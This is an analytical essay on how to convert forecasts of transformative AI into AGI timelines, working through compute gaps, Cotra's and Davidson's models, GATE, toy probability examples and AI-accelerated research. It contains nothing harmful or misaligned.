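A forecaster who defines TAI as AI that *has caused* tenfold growth must add the delay between capability and growth to the date when AI first becomes able to cause that growth. The delay does not apply to forecasts of AGI, or of TAI defined as AI that is *able* to cause tenfold growth.

Suppose a compute-based model predicts AGI in year 10, no earlier system could have raised growth tenfold, and growth lags capability by five years. Under the "able to cause" definition, TAI and AGI both arrive in year 10. Under the "has caused" definition, AGI still arrives in year 10 but TAI arrives in year 15, so the calendar gap from TAI to AGI is minus five years.

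More generally,

$$\text{Calendar gap} = T_{\text{AGI}} - (T_{\text{able}} + L)$$

where *T*<sub>able</sub> is the year when AI first becomes able to cause tenfold growth and *L* is the lag. If a less general system could have done so in year 7, realised TAI would arrive in year 12, still two years after AGI. AGI comes first whenever the lag is longer than the time between the two capabilities.

A lag of a few years can therefore reverse the order in which AGI and tenfold growth arrive. In Davidson's simulations, the world economy is typically growing by about 33% a year (doubling every 2.4 years) two years before AI can readily do all cognitive tasks. His definition of "readily" already allows up to a year for firms to adopt the AI. If growth took more than about two years longer to appear than he assumes, AGI would come first.

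The lag also matters when a forecaster converts a published TAI date into an AGI date. If the published date is year 15 and refers to realised growth, the forecaster should subtract the five-year lag before asking whether AGI needs more compute. Adding extra years for AGI directly to year 15 would count the time firms need to adopt AI as time developers need to build it.

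## Turning extra difficulty into compute and years

A forecaster who thinks AGI is harder than TAI can add a compute gap to the TAI requirement and then find the year in which the larger amount becomes affordable. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to know what the original estimate describes. Some published requirements for TAI already describe something close to AGI, and adding a gap to one of those counts the same difficulty twice.

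### How close Cotra's estimate already is to AGI

In her 2020 report, Cotra describes two kinds of model that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. One would take over a wide range of jobs, making it a "relatively close substitute for an arbitrary human", which is nearly AGI. The other would be an automated scientist that could develop another transformative technology within a couple of years. Her examples include "the strong version of AGI itself", so in this case TAI would come before AGI.

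Her anchors also differ in how close they are to AGI. A childhood and evolution both produce full human intelligence, so the lifetime and evolution anchors don't obviously need raising for AGI.

In the other four anchors, Cotra made the model ten times smaller because it could be somewhat less capable than a person. Her formula for training compute is *F* × *H* × *KP<sup>α</sup>*, where *F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second and *P* is its number of parameters. Undoing the reduction multiplies *F* by ten. In the neural network anchors, *P* also rises tenfold, so with *α* = 0.8, training compute rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude. In the genome anchor, *P* comes from the genome and stays the same, so training compute rises by only one order of magnitude. The weighted average increase over all six anchors is about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

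The gap between Cotra's 2020 estimate and AGI is therefore between zero, if her model could stand in for an arbitrary human, and about 1.4 orders of magnitude, if her allowance for lower capability is right. Cotra already assumed that a transformative model must be able to learn new skills from a few examples, and this was her main reason for giving weight to long horizons, so a forecaster doesn't need to add more because AGI requires the same ability.

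In her 2022 revision, she instead forecast AI that could automate most AI research, and she no longer expected it to learn as efficiently as a person. A forecaster who starts from that revision's compute requirement can therefore add compute for efficient learning without counting it twice.

### AGI requirements that came from a TAI estimate

Two well-known models took their training requirement for AGI from Cotra's estimate for TAI. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a median of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. His summary puts the median year for AGI at 2043 in his model and 2053 in Bio Anchors, "despite using the same distribution over AGI training requirements". That wording suggests he applied Cotra's figures unchanged.

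Davidson explains in his footnotes, however, that the Bio Anchors date is for TAI and that full automation of cognitive work is "a higher bar". He assumes that AGI needs one order of magnitude more effective compute than TAI, so he raises Cotra's median from roughly 10³⁵ FLOP to 10³⁶. Adding another gap to 10³⁶ would count the difference between TAI and AGI twice.

Davidson also cut the probability that training takes more computation than evolution did, from Cotra's 10% to 4%. This works against the first change, lowering the median requirement by about a quarter of an order of magnitude if the rest of the distribution is roughly normal with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The cut is odd for a harder target, since anything that made TAI impossible with 2020 methods would presumably make AGI impossible too. Cotra considered probabilities up to 25% defensible, so Davidson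 may have disagreed with her about TAI as well.

AGI's higher bar affects the comparison between the two dates. Davidson reports that Bio Anchors would put TAI in 2043, 2050 and 2062 as the compute requirement rises in steps of three orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude adds about 2.3 years in the first step and four years in the second. A Bio Anchors date for AGI would therefore be roughly 2057, and Davidson's model brings AGI forward by about 14 years, not ten.

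*GATE* sets its AGI requirement at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, and cites Cotra's estimate for transformative AI as the source. But its target is AI that can do essentially all tasks in the economy, including manual ones, which is a higher bar than Davidson's.

The base years also differ. Cotra's requirement is based on 2020 algorithms, while *GATE* measures efficiency relative to 2025. Five years of better algorithms should have lowered the requirement by about 0.6 orders of magnitude at the rate Cotra assumed, or by 2.4 at the threefold annual improvement that later measurements suggest. The larger reduction would bring the requirement down to about 10³⁴ FLOP. This correction may be larger than the entire compute gap between TAI and AGI, so a forecaster should check the base year before adjusting for the gap.

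| Starting estimate | What it describes | Adjustment for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | A model that can do nearly all remote work, or an automated scientist | Add 0 to 1.4 orders of magnitude |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI that automates most AI research | Add more, including the cost of efficient learning |
| Davidson | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Add nothing |
| *GATE* | AI that can do all tasks, manual ones included | Add nothing, and correct the base year |

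### Shifting the whole distribution

The simplest adjustment adds the same gap to every possible value of the TAI requirement. Let *T* be the TAI requirement and *E*(*t*) the effective compute available in year *t*, both as powers of ten, and let *G* be the gap in orders of magnitude. Then

$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) = P\big(T + G \le E(t)\big) = P\big(T \le E(t) - G\big)$$

The chance of AGI by a given year equals the chance of TAI by the earlier year in which effective compute was *G* orders of magnitude lower. A forecaster can therefore adjust a published TAI forecast without rebuilding its model. Under Cotra's 2020 assumptions, effective compute grows by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of one order of magnitude adds two and a half years. Her 47% chance of TAI by 2050 then becomes a 47% chance of AGI by mid-2052.

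A uniform shift is quick to apply and easy to explain, but it raises the lifetime and evolution anchors by as much as the others, although both are already based on what it took to produce a complete human mind. It also assumes that AGI needs the same multiple of TAI's compute whether TAI turns out to be easy or hard.

### Changing the weights on the anchors

A forecaster with a specific reason to think AGI is harder can change the part of the model it affects. For example, a forecaster who thinks AGI must handle long projects should move probability from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one.

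Cotra's report gives these two anchors weights of 20% and 15%, while the Epoch AI summary gives them 15% and 20%. The report's medians are also further apart, at 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP compared with the summary's 10³² and 10³⁷. The table shows the effect of moving ten percentage points of weight from one anchor to the other. The weights for AGI are only an example.

| Neural network anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight for TAI | Example weight for AGI |
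| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 25% |
| Weighted average, as a power of ten | | 34.2 | 35.3 |

The average requirement across these three anchors rises by about 1.1 orders of magnitude, which understates the effect on early dates. In the year when effective compute reaches 10³¹ FLOP, the short-horizon anchor contributes ten percentage points to the chance of TAI but five to the chance of AGI. Someone who believes AGI is nearly impossible without long-horizon training should expect the near-term chances of TAI and AGI to differ by a large factor, even if the medians are only a few years apart.

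A forecaster can also keep the anchors and change the horizon length directly. Suppose TAI needs an average horizon of about nine hours, the middle of Cotra's medium range, and AGI must also master a skill for which feedback comes only after a year. If every training example had to last a year, training would take about a thousand times as much compute. But developers may need only a few such examples. Cotra points out that if a fraction *p* of the training data has a long horizon, the average horizon is at least *p* times that length. With *p* = 1%, the average is at least 3.7 days, about ten times the horizon for TAI, so training compute rises by about one order of magnitude instead of three.

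How much long-horizon training AGI needs depends on how well skills transfer from short tasks to long ones. Cotra illustrates this with horizons from one second to 32 years, each ten times as long as the one before. A fraction *q* of the training goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on. With *q* = 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. With *q* = 0.2, it is 4.4 years, which raises the training requirement by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra was very uncertain about how much long-horizon training is needed, so horizon lengths are unlikely to give a precise compute gap.

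There is still good reason to expect AGI to need more long-horizon training than a transformative system would. OpenAI's Dota program was mediocre at planning a whole match but so good at fast combat that it won anyway. A transformative system might likewise compensate for poor long-term judgement with speed and skill at shorter tasks, or rely on people to supply the judgement. AGI has to match professionals at essentially every cognitive task, so it can't make up for a weakness in this way.

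### Reading both targets off one curve

The third adjustment replaces the two separate requirements with a curve that relates effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do. AGI is the point where that share reaches 100%, and TAI is the point where it becomes large enough for tenfold growth.

In Open Philanthropy's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. A straight line between those points, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives

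$$\log_{10} C(s) = 31 + 5s$$

where *C*(*s*) is the effective compute needed for AI to do a share *s* of tasks, from 20% upwards. Every extra ten percentage points costs half an order of magnitude. AI that can do half of cognitive tasks needs about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, so if that is enough for TAI, AGI needs 2.5 orders of magnitude more. The straight line is an assumption, though the result is close to the 2.3 orders of magnitude in Davidson's full model.

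*GATE* uses the same kind of line with different end points. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and that share begins to rise when compute is about six orders of magnitude below the requirement for full automation. Each additional ten percentage points then requires about 0.66 orders of magnitude more compute.

The earlier estimates of the automation needed for an eightfold rise in output ran from 50% of tasks to 99%. The two curves convert those shares into compute gaps:

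| Share of tasks needed for TAI | Gap to AGI on Davidson's line | Gap to full automation on *GATE*'s line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.5 orders of magnitude | 3.3 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.3 |
| 77% | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 88% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Economists' disagreement about bottlenecks therefore leads to estimates of the compute gap that range from more than two orders of magnitude to almost nothing. If anything, the gaps on Davidson's line are too large, because the shares in the first column are of all tasks and his line covers only cognitive ones. If people keep doing the physical work, AI must do a larger share of the cognitive work to reach the same total.

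We can also use the table to check Davidson's assumption that AGI needs one order of magnitude more than TAI. On his curve, a system one order of magnitude short of AGI can do 80% of cognitive tasks, so the assumption fits the curve only if TAI requires automating about 80% of them. That is well within the range that economists' models give.

Someone who thinks 50% is enough has to choose between Cotra's compute estimate for TAI and Davidson's for AGI. If Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP is right for AGI, TAI needs only 3 × 10³³ FLOP and should arrive earlier than Cotra's estimate implies. If Cotra's 10³⁵ FLOP is right for TAI, AGI needs about 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP and should arrive later than Davidson's estimate implies. The compute gap between TAI and AGI is the same either way, but the second choice delays both by the time it takes to gain 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute.

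The last stretch of the curve is the least certain. *GATE* uses a straight line for simplicity, but the model also works with any other shape. If the hardest 10% of tasks took two orders of magnitude instead of half of one, the gap in the first row of Davidson's column would grow from 2.5 to 4, while the date for TAI would stay the same. The definition of AGI also matters, because "essentially all" tasks might mean 95% or 99.9%, and a forecaster who assumes a steep final stretch gets very different dates for the two.

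Developers may also be able to do the hardest tasks without training a larger model. In *GATE*, they can make up for each missing order of magnitude of training compute with two orders of magnitude more computation each time they run the model, up to a limit of five. A model trained with a hundredth of the required compute could then do the hardest tasks, but each would cost 10,000 times as much to run. That would close the gap under a definition of AGI that ignores cost, but probably not under one that requires AI to work for no more than a human wage.

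### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not a forecast.

- The TAI requirement, as a power of ten, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 3.
- Effective compute is 10²⁸ FLOP now. It grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year for ten years and by 0.3 a year after that.
- AGI needs exactly two orders of magnitude more than TAI.

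Effective compute reaches 10³⁴ FLOP in year 10, which is the median date for TAI. AGI's median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP. The extra two orders of magnitude take 6.7 years at the slower rate, so AGI's median date is about year 16.7.

The normal distribution gives the probabilities for a particular year. In year 5, effective compute is 10³¹ FLOP. This is one standard deviation below the mean for TAI and 1.67 below the mean for AGI, so the probabilities are 16% and 5%. By year 10 they are 50% and 25%. AGI is therefore about a third as likely as TAI in year 5 and half as likely by year 10, and the ratio continues to rise in later years.

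In practice nobody knows the gap exactly. Suppose it also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and is independent of the TAI requirement. The AGI requirement still has a mean of 36, but its standard deviation rises to

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 3.35$$

The median date for AGI doesn't change. The chance of AGI by year 5 rises from 5% to 7%, and the chance by year 10 rises from 25% to 28%, because the gap might turn out to be small.

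| Year | Effective compute | TAI | AGI, gap of exactly 2 | AGI, uncertain gap | AGI, uncertain gap that is never negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10³¹ | 16% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 10³⁴ | 50% | 25% | 28% | 24% |
| 15 | 3 × 10³⁵ | 69% | 43% | 44% | 41% |
| 20 | 10³⁷ | 84% | 63% | 62% | 59% |

The last column discards the negative gaps that the previous column allows. A normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a 9% chance that the gap is below zero, meaning that AGI needs less compute than TAI. That can't happen if the forecaster's definitions make every AGI a TAI, because any training run that produces AGI then also produces TAI. Discarding the negative gaps removes nearly all of the extra early probability that came from making the gap uncertain, and it moves AGI's median date to about year 17.5.

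If neither target implies the other under a forecaster's definitions, the forecaster should keep the negative gaps, because AGI might arrive before AI is cheap enough to transform the economy.

The gap is probably also correlated with the TAI requirement. In his simulations for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumed that a higher AGI requirement tends to come with a wider effective FLOP gap. If AGI needs very long-horizon training, for example, AI can probably do 20% of tasks with far less compute than AGI needs. If AGI needs little compute, the gap can't be wide. In the toy example, with negative gaps allowed, a correlation of 0.5 between the TAI requirement and the gap raises the chance of AGI by year 5 from 7% to about 10%. A forecaster who thinks TAI is close should therefore use a smaller gap for near-term scenarios than for distant ones.

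### Discarding requirements that developers have already passed

Any broad distribution gives some probability to requirements that developers have already met. In the toy example, there is a 2% chance that TAI needs less than the 10²⁸ FLOP available now. If TAI clearly hasn't arrived, the forecaster can discard those values and scale up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 100%. This lowers the chance of TAI by year 5 from 16% to 14%.

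The correction becomes much larger if years pass without TAI. Suppose effective compute reaches 10³⁴ FLOP in year 10, as expected, but TAI has not arrived. The forecaster must then discard half of the original distribution. The median of what remains is about 10³⁶ FLOP, so the new median date for TAI is year 16.7. If AGI requires exactly two orders of magnitude more compute than TAI, its median date moves to about year 23.4.

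A forecaster should apply the correction to the TAI requirement and then derive the AGI requirement from it. If TAI needs more than 10³⁴ FLOP and AGI needs a hundred times as much as TAI, then AGI needs more than 10³⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who discarded only AGI requirements below 10³⁴ FLOP would get a median AGI date of about year 20, more than three years too early. If the gap is uncertain, the forecaster can draw many pairs of a TAI requirement and a gap, discard every pair that implies TAI should already be here, and calculate the AGI dates from the rest.

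A sharp cut-off is usually too strict, because a company might have had enough compute but lacked the data, or never tried. Cotra used a gradual cut-off that gave almost no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and left the probability above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged. Between the two, the reduction shrank as the requirement rose. She reasoned that AI companies would already have paid for a somewhat larger training run if they had expected it to transform the economy. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

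A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Davidson rejected any simulation that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. For each rejected simulation, he redrew the other inputs but kept the AGI requirement, because Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements for the same reason. The rejections reduced his median effective FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, since a very wide gap would have meant that AI was already doing a noticeable share of the world's work.

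A forecaster who updates Cotra's distribution today can discard more of it than Cotra did in 2020, because developers have since trained much larger models. The comparison must use effective compute in 2020 terms, not physical FLOP.

### How many years an order of magnitude takes

The last step is to divide the gap by the growth rate of effective compute. If compute and algorithms improve by factors of *c* and *a* a year, then

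$$\text{Years} = \frac{G}{\log_{10} c + \log_{10} a}$$

The result depends heavily on which growth rate the forecaster uses:

| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years for a gap of 1 | Years for a gap of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's 2020 assumptions: 2.5 times a year | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Davidson's average without automation: 3.2 times | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Measured growth in *Takeoff speeds update*: 12 times | 1.08 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
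| Compute 5 times, algorithms 3 times | 1.18 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Compute 5 times, algorithms 6 times | 1.48 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The last two rows are scenarios for someone who thinks the measured rate is too low. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, AGI arrives less than two years after TAI at every rate in the last three rows. Using the growth rates of 2020 or 2023 would at least double the delay. Much of the difference between long and short calendar gaps may therefore come from using old growth rates rather than from disagreement about how hard AGI is.

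The relevant rate, however, is the one after TAI becomes possible, and today's rate may not last until then. In the toy example, developers take 3.3 years to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude during the first ten years, but 6.7 years afterwards. If TAI arrives just before a slowdown, the calendar gap will be much longer than current trends suggest.

Limits on spending are the most likely cause of a slowdown. Davidson expected that, without any help from AI, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers devoted a rising share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run, then by about 0.4 once that share reached its limit. Actual growth has been faster than either figure, but the share still can't exceed 100%. Because growth would be faster at first, he expected a short gap to take disproportionately little time. Developers might cross two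 orders of magnitude in two or three years by using a larger share of existing chips for training, while four would take about eight years.

Making more chips is slower. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories in which the time from the start of construction to production averaged 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. In its model, doubling the speed at which the supply of computing power expands much more than doubles the cost. It also assumes that about 30% of AI hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so developers must replace that much before the total can grow.

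Algorithms may also run into limits. *GATE* assumes that they can become at most 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, with a plausible range from 50 times to 100 million times. Improvement slows steadily as efficiency approaches the limit on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, their growth rate would halve after about seven years under the 100,000-fold limit. If the limit were only 50 times, better algorithms could never supply two orders of magnitude on their own, and developers would need more physical compute to supply the rest. These limits are highly speculative, but they all affect AGI more than TAI because AGI comes later on the same curve.

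Slowing growth also means that a harder target delays the late dates in a forecast far more than the early ones. Davidson ran his simulations twice, once with a median AGI requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP and once with a median of about 10³¹:

| Chance that AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks | Median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP | Median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
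| 20% | 2028.6 | 2032.7 | 4 years |
| 50% | 2033.7 | 2043.3 | 10 years |
| 80% | 2044.1 | 2070.3 | 26 years |

The dates are outdated because they assume slower growth than developers have since achieved, but the pattern should hold whenever growth eventually slows. Adding the same number of years to every percentile of a TAI forecast would make the early AGI dates too late and the late ones too early. A forecaster should instead add the gap to the compute requirement and recalculate each date. Davidson's simulations also include the speed-up from AI automating part of its own development, which shortens the time to cross any given gap.

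## When earlier AI speeds up the work on AGI

Dividing the compute gap by the growth rate of effective compute gives the right number of years only if that rate stays the same after TAI arrives, and it probably won't. AI that can transform the economy may also be able to design better algorithms and chips, which would bring AGI sooner. But governments or AI companies could decide to slow development, which would delay AGI.

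### Ten years of research in one

In Cotra's 2022 example, AI systems working as developers make the field progress ten times as fast, so ten years of research take one. The same arithmetic applies to a compute gap. At 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the slower rate in the toy example, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes 6.7 years to close. If TAI speeds up progress fivefold, the gap takes 1.3 years to close, and if it speeds up progress tenfold, the gap takes eight months.

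This is a high estimate of TAI's effect, because part of the growth in effective compute comes from buying more chips, and better algorithms don't add chip factories. Suppose algorithms and chips each contribute half of the growth of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. If TAI makes algorithms improve five times faster but doesn't affect chips, effective compute grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, and closing the gap takes 2.2 years.

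Ten times as much research also isn't ten times as much progress, because researchers tend to find the easier ideas first. In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, each doubling of the total ever spent on software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. He expects that total to grow by about 25% a year as AGI approaches. Suppose AI then makes the research effort in every year ten times what it would otherwise have been. With Davidson's numbers, algorithms improve as follows:

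| Year after the jump in research | Gain without AI, in orders of magnitude | Gain with ten times the research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Progress is about five times as fast in the first year but only about twice as fast by the third. AI's contribution would have to keep growing to sustain a tenfold speed-up. It might well, since better algorithms produce better AI, which can do more of the research.

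### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to simulate this feedback. It divides effective compute into three parts:

$$\text{Effective compute} = \text{software} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent on the largest training run}$$

The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. It multiplies the three parts to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
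2. It converts that figure into the share of tasks AI can do.
3. It adds AI's work to people's work in software research, chip research and the rest of the economy.
4. It calculates how much the extra research improves software and chips, and how much more a larger economy can spend on training.

Human investment also rises faster once people notice what AI can do. Davidson assumes this happens when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The resources people put into chip research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%. The two effects multiply, so if people double their investment and AI doubles what that investment achieves, chip research gets four times the effective input.

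Davidson expects AI to automate its own field before most others, because the work is mostly not physical and AI researchers know their own tasks best and face fewer regulatory barriers. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it might be able to do 40% of those in research, so the acceleration would start well before TAI. A TAI forecast that leaves out this help, as Bio Anchors does, is therefore likely to be too late even before anyone adjusts it for AGI. According to an estimate in Open Philanthropy's report, help from earlier AI brings full automation forward by about six years.

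In the best-guess scenario, crossing the four orders of magnitude between 20% and full automation of cognitive tasks takes about 12 years without AI's help and about five with it. Davidson also ran many simulations with different inputs, and their median is about three years. It is lower partly because the gaps in the simulations are smaller, and partly because the simulations include the possibility that research is much easier to automate than other work. The results range from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 at the 90th.

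These figures start at 20% automation, which is probably too early for TAI. A simpler calculation roughly estimates the time left after a later start. Suppose that without AI's help, the share of tasks AI can do would rise steadily from 20% to 100% over 12 years. Suppose also that the speed of research is inversely proportional to the share of tasks people still do, so it is twice as fast when AI does half of them.

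| Share of tasks AI can do at the start | Years to 100% without AI's help | Years to 100% with AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.3 |

The first row almost exactly matches Davidson's full model. The second is consistent with his finding that the world economy is typically growing by about a third a year two years before full automation. The last row is the least believable, because the formula lets research speed grow without limit as the human share approaches zero. Still, the more automation TAI requires, the shorter the calendar gap becomes, because less work remains and more AI is helping with it.

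### When a wider gap brings AGI earlier

Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks becomes possible at 10³² FLOP if the gap between the two requirements is four orders of magnitude, and at 10³⁴ FLOP if it is two. Counterintuitively, the wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier, because AI can start helping with research sooner. Davidson finds that, with the difficulty of AGI held fixed, shortening the period between 20% and 100% automation by two years delays full automation by about three.

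A forecaster who starts from a TAI requirement gets the opposite result. If TAI takes 10³⁴ FLOP however wide the gap is, a wider gap means that AGI needs more compute and comes later. Both calculations are correct, but Davidson's holds the AGI requirement fixed, while this one holds the TAI requirement fixed. It is therefore a mistake to add years to Davidson's AGI date on the grounds that the gap is wider than he thought.

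### Waiting for experiments

The computing power needed for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 weeks, so research is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

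AI could help more by choosing better experiments. If researchers could learn as much from two weeks of well-chosen experiments as from the original six, the project would take 2.4 weeks and research would be about four times as fast. Forecasters call this ability *research taste*, which also covers setting a research direction and learning from the results. In METR's newer tests, AI was weaker at this kind of judgement than at coding.

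In Davidson's model, a shortage of computing power for experiments can limit software progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) added the same constraint, among several other changes to an earlier model, and this change alone made the forecast arrival of highly capable AI coders about a year later. Companies could partly avoid the constraint by shifting to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments, which would make sense once they had vast amounts of AI labour.

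A better algorithm also doesn't improve AI's abilities until a developer trains a model with it. If a large training run takes three months, AI can't go through ten rounds of improvement in a year, however quickly it has ideas, unless some improvements work without a new run. This delay matters little when the calendar gap is ten years, but a lot when the calculated gap is a few months.

### From automated coder to top expert

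The AI Futures Project's model treats coding and research taste separately. It predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones:

- An **automated coder** could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** also has research taste as good as the company's best researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the company's median researcher.
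- A **top-expert-dominating AI**, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every cognitive task.

To qualify as a TED-AI, a system must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked whether this would include designing a robot that could win a university competition, if someone else did the physical work, and was told that it would.

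None of these milestones is exactly TAI or AGI. Automated coders might speed up AI research without transforming the economy, so they could arrive before TAI. TED-AI has to match top experts, which is harder than matching an ordinary professional, so it could arrive after AGI. If both are true, the time from automated coders to TED-AI is longer than the time from TAI to AGI.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the model's authors, also publish personal forecasts that adjust its results. The dates below are medians from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and the group's other updates. The April 2025 entries are for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than an automated coder.

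| Forecaster and date | Automated coding | TED-AI | Approximate interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Early 2032 | January 2035 | 3 years |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2033 | 3 years |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | Under a year |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | 1 year |

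The TED-AI dates for April 2026 come from applying the shift of about 1.5 years reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough interval, since both forecasters are uncertain about both dates. But the intervals changed little in April, even though both forecasters moved their dates more than a year earlier. Because of faster progress in coding, they expected the whole sequence to start sooner but to take about as long as before.

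Lifland's interval between automated coding and TED-AI is about three years, compared with roughly six in his model. In January 2026 he put automated coding about 1.5 years later than the model's date, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and he put TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier. He thinks the model's interval is too long because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Those effects take longer to appear than better software, but three to six years is long enough for them to matter.

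Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ mostly because they assume different rates of AI improvement at research taste. In a comment on their April forecasts, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland said he set this rate at 2.1, while Kokotajlo set it at 3.0. If Kokotajlo used Lifland's value and changed nothing else, the time his model predicts between automated coder and superintelligence would rise from 1 year to 1.75 years.

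There is little direct evidence for either value. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when automated coding will arrive more than its forecast of how fast progress will be afterward. The model also uses a very rough conversion from research ability to general ability to determine when an AI researcher becomes something like AGI.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also criticises the earlier part of the model. Changing one assumption about how quickly time horizons grow could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model avoids that assumption, but it doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it can't be used to estimate the interval after automated coding. The AI Futures team has since added other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, including one based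 on how much AI speeds up programmers.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Once AI does all the research, progress could keep accelerating or gradually lose momentum. The AI Futures Project compares how long successive doublings of AI's speed-up take. If each doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before and the first takes *D* years, then *n* doublings take

$$D\,(1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{\,n-1}) = D\,\frac{1-b^{\,n}}{1-b}$$

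If *b* is below one, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it is above one, each takes longer, because good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In the group's earlier model, released in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*, *b* was about 0.7. At that value, if the first doubling took six months, the first five would take about 17 months in total and make research 32 times as fast.

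In the newer model, the median value is about 1.2 when improvements in research taste are the only source of acceleration, so five doublings would take 45 months. But the uncertainty is large. According to AI Futures Project, the doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as quickly as in the earlier model.

AGI could still be near if *b* is above one, because developers can buy more computing power and a fairly small gap may need only one or two doublings. The value of *b* matters far more for what happens after AGI, when AI might go through many doublings on the way to superintelligence.

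### The speed-up so far

The most direct measurement so far is the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If the same multiple applied to the toy example, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take 3.5 years to close instead of 6.7. AI that could transform the economy would presumably help more than the models of 2026 did, but higher spending may account for part of Anthropic's acceleration.

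Bottlenecks could explain why the company's progress fell short of the twelvefold productivity gain that its staff reported. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. But the staff may instead have overestimated the gain. AI Futures Project cites an earlier METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. Only this second explanation implies that AI is still far from speeding up individual tasks twelvefold.

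One year of faster progress also doesn't show whether the speed-up will reinforce itself. To tell, forecasters would need to compare how long at least two successive doublings took, and a 1.9-fold increase is slightly less than one doubling. The result is compatible with a *b* of either 0.7 or 1.2.

The pace of progress in 2026 already includes help from AI. If a forecaster expects TAI to make research ten times as fast as people could alone, multiplying the 2026 pace by ten would count the help from existing AI twice. If AI already makes progress 1.9 times as fast, TAI would raise the 2026 pace by a factor of about 5.3 (10 ÷ 1.9).

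### Deliberate pauses

A pause in AI development widens the calendar gap only if it delays AGI more than TAI. A pause that ends before TAI arrives may delay both by about the same amount. There are reasons to expect a pause after TAI but before AGI. AI that was visibly replacing workers or automating research would give governments a much stronger motive to intervene than earlier systems did, and AI companies might hesitate to build something more capable. Competition would discourage a pause, since any country or company that paused might lose its lead.

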